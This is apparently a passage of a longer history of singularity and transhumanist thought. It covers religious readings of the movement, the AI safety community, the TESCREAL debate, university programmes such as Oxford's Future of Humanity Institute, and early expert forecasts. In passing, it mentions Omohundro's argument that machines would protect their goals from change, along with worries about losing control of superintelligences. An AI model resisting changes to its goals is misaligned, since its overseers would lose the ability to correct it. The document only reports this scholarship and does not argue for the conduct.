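In *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, Oliver Krüger (2021), of the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, found further differences. Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in great detail, whereas Vinge held that nobody can know what follows the singularity. In Christianity, salvation depends on God's judgement of how people have lived, while Moravec, Kurzweil and similar authors offered immortality to everyone alive at the time. Krüger also found sources outside the Bible. Eighteenth-century historians already believed that progress speeds up, and Edward Gibbon described it as "infinitely slow in the beginning, and increasing by degrees with redoubled velocity". Americans had long spoken of science as a new frontier, and Krüger thought writers on the singularity took over this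 image of a last boundary to cross.

Krüger said he was not judging whether a singularity is technically feasible, yet he concluded that it is a cultural rather than a technological idea. He could not know this without judging its feasibility, because an idea with a long cultural history can also describe something engineers can build.

Geraci used the example of Japan to show that enthusiasm for robots need not take an apocalyptic form. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in rocks, rivers and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. He inferred that a society's religious background affects how people receive technology. This is plausible, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and he admitted that scholars needed much more data. Another contributor to the 2019 symposium, Syed Mustafa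 Ali, objected that Geraci had left out the history and politics of race and colonialism.

### Readers and officials

Geraci also tried to find out how far these beliefs had spread. He surveyed robotics hobbyists, partly through the website robots.net, and found that 30% had read at least one of the books. People who answer such a survey may be unusually interested in the subject, and those who read Kurzweil don't necessarily believe him. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, though many of the older staff had read *Mind Children*. He concluded that the promise of immortality had no bearing on the details of robotics research.

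He found clearer signs of influence in Washington. William Sims Bainbridge, a programme director at the National Science Foundation, helped edit the reports of government-sponsored conferences on using technology to enhance people. He was also a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wanted to make mind uploading possible. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a national nanotechnology programme, and lawmakers wrote concerns about cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines into a 2003 act. In 2007 the staff of a congressional committee discussed the singularity in a report on nanotechnology.

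This is good evidence that believers reached people who controlled research money. Geraci went further and credited Kurzweil and other advocates of the singularity with persuading Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. He did not compare their influence with that of the companies and universities that stood to receive the money, so he could not tell how much they contributed.

### The politics of the believers

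Geraci treated the believers as a fairly uniform group, but James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, was more interested in their disagreements. He knew them as an insider, having been a director of the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded. In 2005 he and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

Millennialism is the belief that a radically better world is about to replace the present one, often after a catastrophe. In an essay whose abstract appears in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), Hughes argued that modern hopes and fears about technology fall into the same types as religious millennialism. Some types bias people towards exaggerating the risk of catastrophe, others towards playing it down, and some encourage fatalism.

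In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) found that most singularity believers were fatalistic. Religious millennialists usually expect history to follow God's plan whatever people do, and Kurzweil likewise insisted that the trends he described had continued through wars, plagues and depressions. Hughes thought this helped to explain why many believers were libertarians, since nobody needs a government to bring about something inevitable. He called the Singularity Institute "messianic" because it hoped a small group of programmers could save humanity by building a friendly superintelligence. But the institute thought the outcome depended on what people did, which is nearly the opposite of fatalism, so people Hughes counted as millennialists could give very different advice about AI.

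His figures came from surveys of the association's members in 2003, 2005 and 2007. Left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. In 2007 about two-thirds of respondents were atheists, agnostics or other non-theists, and only a minority of transhumanists expected a singularity by 2050.

The minority had richer supporters, however, including Peter Thiel, the PayPal founder and main backer of the Singularity Institute. According to Hughes, libertarians and singularity believers campaigned in 2009 to take over the association's board, pushed out the left and then dominated the movement with the help of Thiel's money. Hughes was on the losing side, so his account is partly a participant's complaint. His surveys are still a good reason not to infer most transhumanists' beliefs from what their richest donor funded.

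Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, read transhumanists' essays and magazines as political writing. In work published in 2021, she found that the movement's ideas had also changed over time. The Extropians of the late 1980s and 1990s looked forward to boundless expansion, with free individuals and markets driving progress. Later authors, especially Bostrom, presented some of the same technologies as threats to human existence. Her history makes it hard to treat transhumanism as a single faith with fixed beliefs, and helps explain how people who once wanted to hasten superintelligence came to work on preventing a disaster.

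### Living for ever without God

The anthropologist Abou Farman did fieldwork among immortalists, people who hope to live indefinitely by technological means. Many supported cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that a later generation can revive them. Others expected to merge with machines or upload their minds. *On not dying* (Farman, 2020) covers these hopes, from the history of the movement to visions of a mind that spreads through the cosmos.

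Geraci saw borrowed religion, but Farman saw a problem that secular people have made for themselves. They want to extend life, but they also have to accept death without the comfort of a soul or an afterlife. The language of cryonics reflects this difficulty. Cultural Anthropology's *Speculative Matter*, a page about an earlier article by Farman, lists "person", "patient", "corpse" and "de-animated" body as competing terms that express different secular views of death. Calling a frozen body a patient rather than a corpse implies that the people who store it are more like doctors than undertakers.

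Langford noted in *Biopolitics In Extremis* that Farman concentrated on the philosophy and said little about daily work at the freezing facilities. Farman's book is therefore a better guide to what immortalists think is at stake than to how they spend their time.

Farman's explanation and Geraci's can both be true, because people who reject a religion may keep the hopes it taught them. In *Freeze, die, come to life*, Bernstein (2015) drew on fieldwork in Russia to describe transhumanists who argued among themselves about religion and were also in conflict with the Russian Orthodox Church.

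Scholars still disagree about whether to call transhumanism a religion. Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, made a new case that it is one, drawing on the psychologist and philosopher William James. James held that mystical experiences are hard to put into words, seem to reveal a deep truth, pass quickly and feel as though they come from outside. Horváth and Lovász looked for similar experiences in transhumanists' accounts, including those of virtual reality. They also asked whether a video conference might be an early transhumanist ritual, on the grounds that participants leave their bodies behind. A definition that might include video conferences would also cover many ordinary work meetings, so it does little to distinguish transhumanism from other movements.

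### How AI safety recruited

By the 2020s, some researchers were studying the much larger community that had grown up around the risks of AI. Many of its ideas came from Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their circle. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined it in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is the set of habits and institutions by which a group decides what it knows. They analysed four parts of this one:

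- **Community-building:** online forums and career advice
- **Forecasting:** predictions about when advanced AI will arrive
- **Research:** papers on how to make AI systems safe
- **Prizes:** competitions that pay for ideas and arguments

They found that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. Their opening example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, moves on to the online forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers on the same forums.

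Money accelerated this, especially in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up the Future Fund, which gave grants to many of the community's organisations, researchers and media projects. The fund closed after his company went bankrupt the same year, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards, so by then it evidently did not depend on any single donor.

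*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of the forum LessWrong, shows how the site selects its members. Moderators read every newcomer's first contribution, and users vote posts and comments up or down. The study cites survey data in which 56.5% of members worked in computing and 67.1% were atheists. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that AI safety researchers built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

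Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities, such as researchers on AI ethics, in any depth, so we cannot tell how unusual the AI safety community's practices are. Medical charities, for example, also give grants, advise students and award prizes. The study does show that many people in AI safety learned about the subject from the same few books and websites. Their agreement on a forecast is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who had reached it independently.

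### An argument about ancestry

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once belonged to these circles, made a much harsher case in the same year. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligent life to spread through space. Rationalists here are members of the community Yudkowsky founded to improve reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence to try to do the most good they can, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

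Gebru and Torres used texts by leading figures, journalists' investigations of funding, and histories of eugenics (the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children), according to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). They concluded that the movements descend from eugenics through transhumanism and share utopian and apocalyptic hopes. They also claim that racist, sexist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's institute.

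Transhumanism does have a real historical link to eugenics, because the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. But other scholars trace the movement to different origins. Hughes began with Francis Bacon and the Enlightenment, and named the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane as a closer forerunner. He wrote that Haldane rejected the authoritarianism of eugenics. Torres, in a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, added the Russian Cosmists of the nineteenth century. These genealogies can all be true, because the movement has many sources, but none of them can establish what its members believe today.

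For evidence about the present day, Gebru and Torres relied on offensive statements by prominent figures, support for the political scientist Charles Murray, and a widespread interest in IQ. These are fair grounds for criticising the people concerned, but it would take a survey to find out how common such attitudes are among thousands of others.

The claim about money has a similar weakness. Jaiswal reports that, by Gebru and Torres's account, current and former billionaires such as Elon Musk, Thiel and Bankman-Fried have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. The movement did have personal links to the AI companies. Thiel was an early investor in DeepMind, whose founders had spoken at the 2010 Singularity Summit. But investors can also fund AGI in the hope of making a fortune, and published statements and donor lists rarely show which motive mattered more.

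Both 2024 papers appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the issue's editors argued that a small group of wealthy industrialists limits what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. The issue was openly critical of the industry, so its portrait is unlikely to be neutral.

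Gebru and Torres also argued that nobody can properly test a system that is meant to do everything, because testers need to know what it is for. This is an engineering argument, and its merit doesn't depend on whether the people building such systems have heard of transhumanism.

Brennan replied in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label presents people who disagree with one another as followers of one ideology. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects a superhuman machine to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that if AI is delayed, people it could have saved will die. Gebru and Torres put both men in the bundle. Brennan conceded that the two share assumptions that would surprise an outsider, such as that human minds are not unique and that our descendants should spread across the stars, but argued that an outsider might equally find that American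 Republicans and Democrats agree on a great deal, including elections and free speech.

The concession and the objection are both right. The label helps explain why Yudkowsky and Andreessen argue about the same questions, but it doesn't help predict which side either will take.

### Does a religious shape count against a forecast?

Some believers in the singularity did not object to the comparison with religion. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and printed a joke picture of himself as a street prophet announcing the end. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, one of the larger transhumanist groups, teaches that technology may help to fulfil Mormon prophecies of immortality. Others resented the comparison. Yudkowsky insisted that the singularity was sharply distinct from religion, and Hughes quotes a list of differences that someone, presumably a believer, had added to Wikipedia.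 According to the list, the singularity is uncertain, depends on human action and involves no revenge on unbelievers. This describes the Singularity Institute's position reasonably well, but it fits poorly with Kurzweil's confidence that the singularity would arrive in 2045.

A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. When the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed around 1930 that the universe had expanded from a tiny beginning, some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like the biblical creation. Astronomers later found strong evidence for it. Geraci's parallels concern only the form of the singularity story, while the Bringsjords, who called the belief a matter of faith, were at least criticising the argument for it.

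The origins of a belief matter when someone offers its popularity as evidence. Zorpette suspected wishful thinking in dates that came just in time to save the forecasters, and Krüger recounts an earlier observation that supports him. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a professor at MIT, noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds tended to expect the breakthrough around the time they turned 70. But Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later looked for the same pattern in a larger collection of AI forecasts and did not find it.

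Critics of Gebru and Torres have made the same mistake about origins. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the pair's own talk of millenarianism to Christian and political debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. Even if this history is correct, it does not make them wrong about AI companies.

In 2010, Geraci wrote that the religious influence deserved study whether or not the predictions were accurate. He was less careful in 2018, when he argued in *Engineering Prophecies* that the parallels with religion themselves make intelligent machines and immortal robot bodies less likely, because no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. That record is one-sided, since nobody would be left to write about the end of the world if it had happened. Geraci also acknowledged that Moravec and Kurzweil, unlike earlier prophets, could point to measurable progress.

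In 2018 he thought Moravec's vision looked little closer than it had in the 1980s, and he doubted that Kurzweil's work at Google on suggesting email replies would lead to godlike machines. Nobody has copied a human mind into a computer, so he has been right about uploading so far, but language models showed within a few years that he was wrong about how far machine intelligence had come.

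## Which universities set up programmes, and did they study the singularity?

Popular accounts of "singularity studies" are wrong to say that Stanford and Keio have founded dedicated programmes since the 2010s. They are about half right in saying the same of Oxford, where researchers worked on superintelligence for years, but at an institute that opened in 2005 and had a much wider purpose. Cambridge later opened two similar centres. The word "singularity" appeared in the names of a Californian training company, a short-lived institute at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, and a Japanese society.

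### Oxford's institute for big questions

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005 to study what its members called "big-picture questions for human civilization". Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, found it surprising that the institute started at all. Academic funders usually prefer a subject with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in one discipline, and the institute began with none of these. Sandberg worked there from January 2006, so he knows its history well but is hardly neutral.

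The first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. Bostrom heard about the plan from fellow philosopher Julian Savulescu and made his case to the university's fundraisers. Members of the institute also liked to say that someone had seated him next to Martin at a donor dinner. Martin's gift paid for a school of interdisciplinary research, now the Oxford Martin School, which gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012.

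That was enough to pay three researchers besides Bostrom. They had to produce work that other academics would recognise, but did not have to teach. Their first large project, from 2006 to 2008, was part of a European Union programme on the ethics of human enhancement. The Oxford team studied ways to raise people's mental abilities, which was close to Vinge's intelligence amplification. But they asked whether people ought to enhance their minds and how it would affect society, not whether it would bring about a singularity.

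A 2007 workshop on brain emulation came closer to the singularity. Sandberg and Bostrom turned its results into a "roadmap" of the technical steps to emulating a brain. Chalmers's argument from brain emulation needed this kind of study.

Between November 2005 and July 2007, the small team produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. Sandberg admits that the team did some of this work to satisfy grant requirements. He quotes someone in an online discussion who explained that the institute had too little money from private donors, so it had to seek academic funding and do less relevant research in return.

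### The turn to AI

Bostrom and his colleagues had discussed the risks of AI for years, but AI was not yet central to their academic work. In 2009 he began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 the institute held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first conference explicitly about AI. Participants received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke. Over the next two years the institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to do technical research on AI safety. By then it had largely wound down its work on enhancement, which its members expected to matter less in the coming years than AI or global catastrophes.

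In December 2012 the institute held its second Winter Intelligence Conference, on the impacts of AGI, alongside Goertzel's annual AGI conference, which met in Oxford that year. This let people trying to build general AI stay on and discuss its consequences with people who worried about them. In September 2013 the institute hosted a third meeting, on the philosophy and theory of AI. Daniel Dennett attended, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, gave the keynote.

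The Oxford Martin School also funded a Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which began in 2011. It fits the popular account better than Oxford's other projects because it started in the 2010s and focused on technology. Its mission was to "analyze possibilities related to long-range technological change" and the social effects of technologies that might transform society, which was broad enough to include a singularity among many other subjects.

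The programme's best-known result concerned ordinary automation and did not depend on machines becoming more intelligent than people. Carl Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, wanted to know which jobs computers could take over. They and a group of other researchers first judged 70 occupations by hand. Frey and Osborne then trained a program on those judgements and used it to rate 702 occupations by the skills each one required, such as persuasion or manual dexterity. They concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They estimated only what technology could do, not how many employers would use it or how many new jobs would appear, but many people have quoted the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

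Vincent Müller, a philosopher who joined the institute through this programme, ran much of its work on AI conferences. He and Bostrom later polled experts about when human-level AI would arrive.

### Who paid, and for what

Sandberg's final report includes unusually detailed figures for the institute's income:

| Source | Period or year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, initial grant and extensions | 2006–12 | £1.3 million |
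| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–14 | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–16 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, a charity | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy, a foundation | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

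The institute's work for Amlin shows how funding could divert it from its own questions. Insurers relied on the same few computer models of catastrophes, and Amlin wanted to know whether an error in these models could cause many insurers to fail at once. The researchers produced a scoring system for this risk in 2015. Sandberg thought the work useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute handed it to another group at Oxford.

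This changed after *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Open Philanthropy, whose main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave money with few conditions because it shared the institute's aims. Its 2018 grant was about three times the combined total in the first four rows of the table. The donation behind that grant was the largest the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, though the institute never managed to spend a large part of it.

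With this money the institute grew to about 40 staff just before the Covid-19 pandemic, not counting interns, summer fellows and visitors. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up a programme on the governance of AI, which became the institute's largest team. Other groups worked on pandemics, the ethics of future populations and how to choose between good causes. In 2018 the institute began hiring promising young researchers on two-year contracts, because applicants for its ordinary jobs often seemed too narrowly specialised.

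Some of the AI research was practical. According to Ough, Jan Leike, who had worked at the institute, helped create the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, and Owain Evans and two research scholars built a widely used test of whether models' answers are true. Members also began publishing regularly at AI conferences, partly because many AI researchers doubted that AI safety involved any real science.

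Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied the singularity among many other topics. Bostrom analysed the take-off to superintelligence, and Sandberg surveyed the mathematical models of a singularity. The institute grew fastest when it turned to questions that did not depend on an intelligence explosion, such as how governments should regulate AI.

### Why Oxford closed the institute

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising money or hiring staff, with occasional exceptions. The governance team left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Many junior researchers left too. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

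Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff joked about a unit of administrative effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Delays also stopped some research. Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19, and a donor offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world. This required outside software engineers, and the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept.

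Critics, including some former members, put more of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, formerly its administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The faculty reproved staff for using Gmail instead of the university's email system and for travelling without risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. These were minor matters, but together they gave the institute a reputation for being difficult.

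The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the scheme for young researchers, made a more substantial criticism in a letter when he resigned in August 2021. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that Cotton-Barratt had meant well, but that the letter had set the institute back by about a year.

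The two sides also valued different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty cared about much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute cared about "cool ideas that could improve the world". In the early years the institute was short of money and had to write papers that philosophers would recognise. Once it had rich donors, it no longer needed the faculty's approval for its research, but it still needed the faculty to sign contracts and accept grants.

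In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to make it public. In the email he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. During those months the institute had no director and its future was in doubt.

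Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had not influenced its decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. In its public statement, it said only that it regularly reviews how it organises research and that it recognises the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field".

These explanations are compatible. An institute that wanted to hire quickly and work with companies was a poor match for a slow-moving faculty, and poor relations made negotiations harder. Oxford is less likely to have objected to the subject itself, because the same faculty housed the Global Priorities Institute, which also studied the far future and outlived Bostrom's institute. Ough describes the Global Priorities Institute as "less zany" and easier for other academics to understand. One academic from another department did have the impression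 that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for" Bostrom's institute.

Staff had tried to save the institute by moving it to the physics department, to one of Oxford's colleges, or out of the university. None of these plans worked, partly because many staff valued the connection with Oxford. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure when a university IT worker asked for his computer back.

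### Cambridge's two centres

In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Tallinn provided the seed money. Ó hÉigeartaigh became its founding executive director while still working at Oxford, and Sandberg recalls that he worked on the bus between the two cities.

The founders wanted to study and reduce risks that could end humanity or destroy civilisation. The intelligence explosion was clearly one of their reasons for starting the centre, since the university's announcement that November opened with I. J. Good's 1965 paper. But the centre also covered engineered diseases, climate change, ecosystem collapse and nuclear war, so researchers could work there without studying superintelligence. It had very few staff at first and hired its first group of postdoctoral researchers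 in 2015, when larger grants arrived.

Cambridge's second body, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, concentrated on AI. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave it £10 million over ten years. It opened in October 2016 with the philosopher Stephen Cave as director and partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Its researchers compared machine intelligence with that of animals, studied how films and novels shape people's expectations of AI, and asked how to make automated decisions fair and open to inspection. They also studied the long-term future of AI, as one topic among several.

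The £10 million was important for the field in Britain. It was more than twice what the Oxford institute had received from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors in its first decade. It also came from a general funder of research, whereas most of Oxford's later money came from a donor that already agreed with the institute. An established charity was evidently willing to fund work on the future of AI when the proposal also covered nearer-term problems.

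Both centres still exist. In 2023 they and a third centre, which designs AI, joined the larger Institute for Technology and Humanity at Cambridge.

### Stanford's hundred-year study

The first Singularity Summit in 2006 used Stanford's name, but the university never founded a programme on the subject. Its main contribution in the 2010s was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, announced in December 2014. Eric Horvitz, who had led the AI society's panel on long-term futures, and his wife Mary Horvitz funded it. A standing committee appoints a new panel of experts about every five years to review AI and its effects on society. The study produces a series of reports and has no research institute or students of its own.

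In a founding memo, Horvitz suggested 18 topics, including privacy, law, warfare, the economy and the loss of control of AI systems. On loss of control, he noted that some people feared superintelligences that would not act as humans wished, and asked what research could help to understand and prevent a dangerous intelligence explosion. This was more open than the scepticism he had reported on behalf of the 2009 panel.

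Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first panel, which had 17 members. Their September 2016 report described how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030 in eight areas, including transport, health care, education and work. They found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They wrote that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to in the near future, and that a race of superhuman robots was not coming soon and was probably impossible.

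The panel did not support the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. A review of one city over fourteen years can't show that superhuman machines are impossible, though it can reasonably leave superintelligence aside. Most of Horvitz's other topics received far more attention than his question about an intelligence explosion. The second panel, in 2021, included a short section on the prospects for more general AI and judged that the field was still far from a fully general system.

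The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly scoreboard comes closer to the subject than either report, but it is a single project by economists, not a programme.

### The university that wasn't one

Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize competitions for inventors, started Singularity University in 2008. They rented space at NASA's Ames Research Center, near the headquarters of Google and many other technology companies. Diamandis modelled Singularity University on the International Space University, which he had helped to found and which brought people from different fields together for an intensive summer. Google was an early sponsor.

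Singularity University's first summer course, in 2009, lasted nine weeks and cost $25,000. About 1,200 people applied for 40 places. Students heard lectures on AI, robotics, biotechnology, nanotechnology, energy, space and finance, then worked in teams on projects that might improve the lives of a billion people within ten years. The university also ran much shorter courses for executives and later charged around $12,000 a week for them.

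Singularity University was not a university in the usual sense, as it had no accreditation, awarded no degrees and had no permanent research faculty. Most of its lecturers held jobs elsewhere and came for a few days. NASA was mainly its landlord, though its location on NASA property may have given visitors the impression that NASA ran it.

Singularity University's name attracted attention, but its courses were about innovation and starting companies and had little to do with the singularity. Kurzweil lectured on his law of accelerating returns, and the staff taught students to look for "exponential technologies", whose performance doubles at regular intervals. This was the modest version of what Yudkowsky called Accelerating Change. A student could use falling sensor prices to plan a business without believing that machines would ever surpass people.

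Singularity University began as a non-profit and became a company in the early 2010s. From 2015 Google paid for the summer course so that students could attend free, but later withdrew its support. The organisation laid off staff, left the NASA site and adopted the name Singularity Group. In the mid-2020s it was still selling courses and events, mainly to executives and companies. By then it had taught thousands of people but had contributed very little to research on whether a singularity would happen.

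### Keio and Aoyama Gakuin

Keio University set up a laboratory on its Shonan Fujisawa Campus (SFC), south-west of Tokyo. According to Keio Research Institute at SFC's *AI & Society Laboratory*, it opened on 6 July 2016 to study how AI and robots affect society and to help design laws and institutions for them. Its director is Fumio Shimpo, a professor of policy management. The word "singularity" does not appear in the laboratory's account of its aims.

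The laboratory lists twelve researchers, nearly all of whom hold posts elsewhere at Keio. They belong to groups on information law, technology, management, creativity and economics, and another group coordinates them. For example, the lawyers examine what legal rules AI needs, and the economists study its effects on employment and growth. The partners include a government research agency, the recipe website Cookpad and a consulting company.

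The laboratory's technical group touches on the singularity. Its plans include work on general-purpose AI, models of emotion in human and animal brains, and an "emotional engine" that would help a machine judge which values matter. The laboratory's partners include the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit that aims to build AGI by imitating the structure of the brain. Koichi Takahashi, who leads the AI development work, has written about possible futures for machine intelligence, including one in which a single superintelligence gains a decisive lead. At least one member has therefore studied the singularity, but the laboratory as a whole is a programme on AI and society.

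The better Japanese example is the Singularity Institute, which Aoyama Gakuin University opened in Tokyo in April 2018. Its directors were Elin McCready, a linguist, and Toshihiko Nozue, a specialist in libraries and education. McCready defined the singularity as the point at which AI exceeds human beings, and argued that what happens then depends on the AI people build now, much as an adult's personality depends on their childhood. She concluded that people should decide what kind of society they want, and examine the ethics of AI, before that point.

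McCready's argument is a reply to Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee what follows the singularity. The comparison with childhood is weak evidence, because a self-improving machine might rewrite its own program, but Omohundro's argument that machines would protect their goals from change gives McCready some support.

The institute's largest public event was an exhibition at the university from 16 November to 15 December 2019. The press release, Aoyama Gakuin University Singularity Research Institute's *The Shape of Things to Come* (2019), explains that the title came from a book in which H. G. Wells imagined the future up to 2106. Because 2019 was halfway between the book's publication and that date, it seemed a good time to look at the future again. Nine artists took part, two of whom together made a work from social media material. Arts Council Tokyo's *Aoyama Gakuin University Singularity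 Research Institute "Knowledge Exhibition" Project* records a one-year grant for the exhibition from the city's festival fund.

The institute's nine accompanying talks and workshops were mostly about technology that already existed, although the stated reason for the whole project was humanity's approach to the singularity. One speaker asked why Google Maps gives imperfect directions, and another taught beginners to use machine learning in a simple programming language. Other sessions covered AI ethics, copyright, future libraries and a globe-shaped device for searching a library's catalogue. Only Karl-Friedrich Lenz, a law professor, promised to discuss the singularity itself, in a talk on the European Union's new ethics guidelines for AI.

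The institute lasted less than four years. Aoyama Gakuin University's *AGU Research Report 2021* (2022) lists all the university's project institutes as of 31 March 2022, and the Singularity Institute is not among them. It is also missing from the following year's list, in *AGU Research Report 2022* (2023).

Both lists do include a new Institute for Technological and Social Transformation under Shigeo Kawashima, who had been the Singularity Institute's deputy director. Its subjects are creativity, future libraries, digital maps and the ethics of AI and robots, all of which were on the programme in 2019. Aoyama Gakuin University does not call it a successor, but much of the work evidently continued under a name without "singularity". With support from three companies and the local government, the institute also prepared a workshop where children and others could learn by making things with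 3D printers and laser cutters.

The university has not published a reason for the change. The old institute did not necessarily fail, because Aoyama's project institutes mostly depend on outside grants and often close when the money runs out. Of the 19 on the 2022 list, three were gone a year later, including one on the early history of medieval Europe.

The Japan Society of Singularity Studies, which is not a university programme, is the only one of these bodies that presents the singularity as its own academic field. Its president is Kento Sasano, who works on social informatics and AI education. The society published the preface to a textbook of singularity studies on a blogging site in September 2024 and the first lesson in November. Its themes are AI ethics, the social effects of technology, coexistence and communication between people and AI, and the redesign of social systems. Keio's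 laboratory and Aoyama's institute covered many of the same topics. The society has not yet developed a theory or research method that would distinguish its field from the study of AI and society.

### Name and purpose compared

In the table, the singularity counts as part of a body's purpose if its founders or directors mentioned the singularity, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion when they set out its aims.

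| Body | Opened | In its name? | In its purpose? | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | No | No | Existential risk, human enhancement, superintelligence, AI governance |
| Singularity University, California | 2008 | Yes | No | Courses on technology and business |
| Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, Oxford | 2011 | No | No | Automation and long-range technological change |
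| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | No | No, though its launch announcement cited Good | Threats to humanity from several sources |
| One Hundred Year Study, Stanford | 2014 | No | Yes, as part of one topic in 18 | Periodic reports on AI and society |
| AI and Society Laboratory, Keio | 2016 | No | No | Law, economics, design and AI development |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 2016 | No | No | Ethics, culture and the nature of intelligence |
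| Singularity Institute, Aoyama Gakuin | 2018 | Yes | Yes | Ethics, art, education and libraries |
| Japan Society of Singularity Studies | By 2024 | Yes | Yes | Teaching material on AI and society |

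## What did expert surveys and scenario studies forecast, and how have they fared?

In the best-known surveys from 2009 to 2023, the median estimate for a 50% chance of human-level AI usually fell between 2040 and 2061. It is too early to judge those forecasts, but some narrower ones can already be checked. For example, AI solved famous problems in mathematics about two decades earlier than researchers expected in 2023.

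Surveys and scenario analysis helped bring the subject into peer-reviewed journals, because a referee could check a questionnaire or a diagram without first deciding whether a singularity would happen.

### Polls at conferences

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, reported one of the first of these surveys. The researchers asked 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference when AI would match a third-grade pupil (a child of about nine), pass the Turing test, do Nobel-quality research and surpass the human level. The median estimates for a 50% chance of the first three were 2030, 2040 and 2045, respectively. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, when some participants asked which Turing test the question meant, the researchers told them to imagine an hour of conversation, because a chatbot might get through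 five minutes with tricks.

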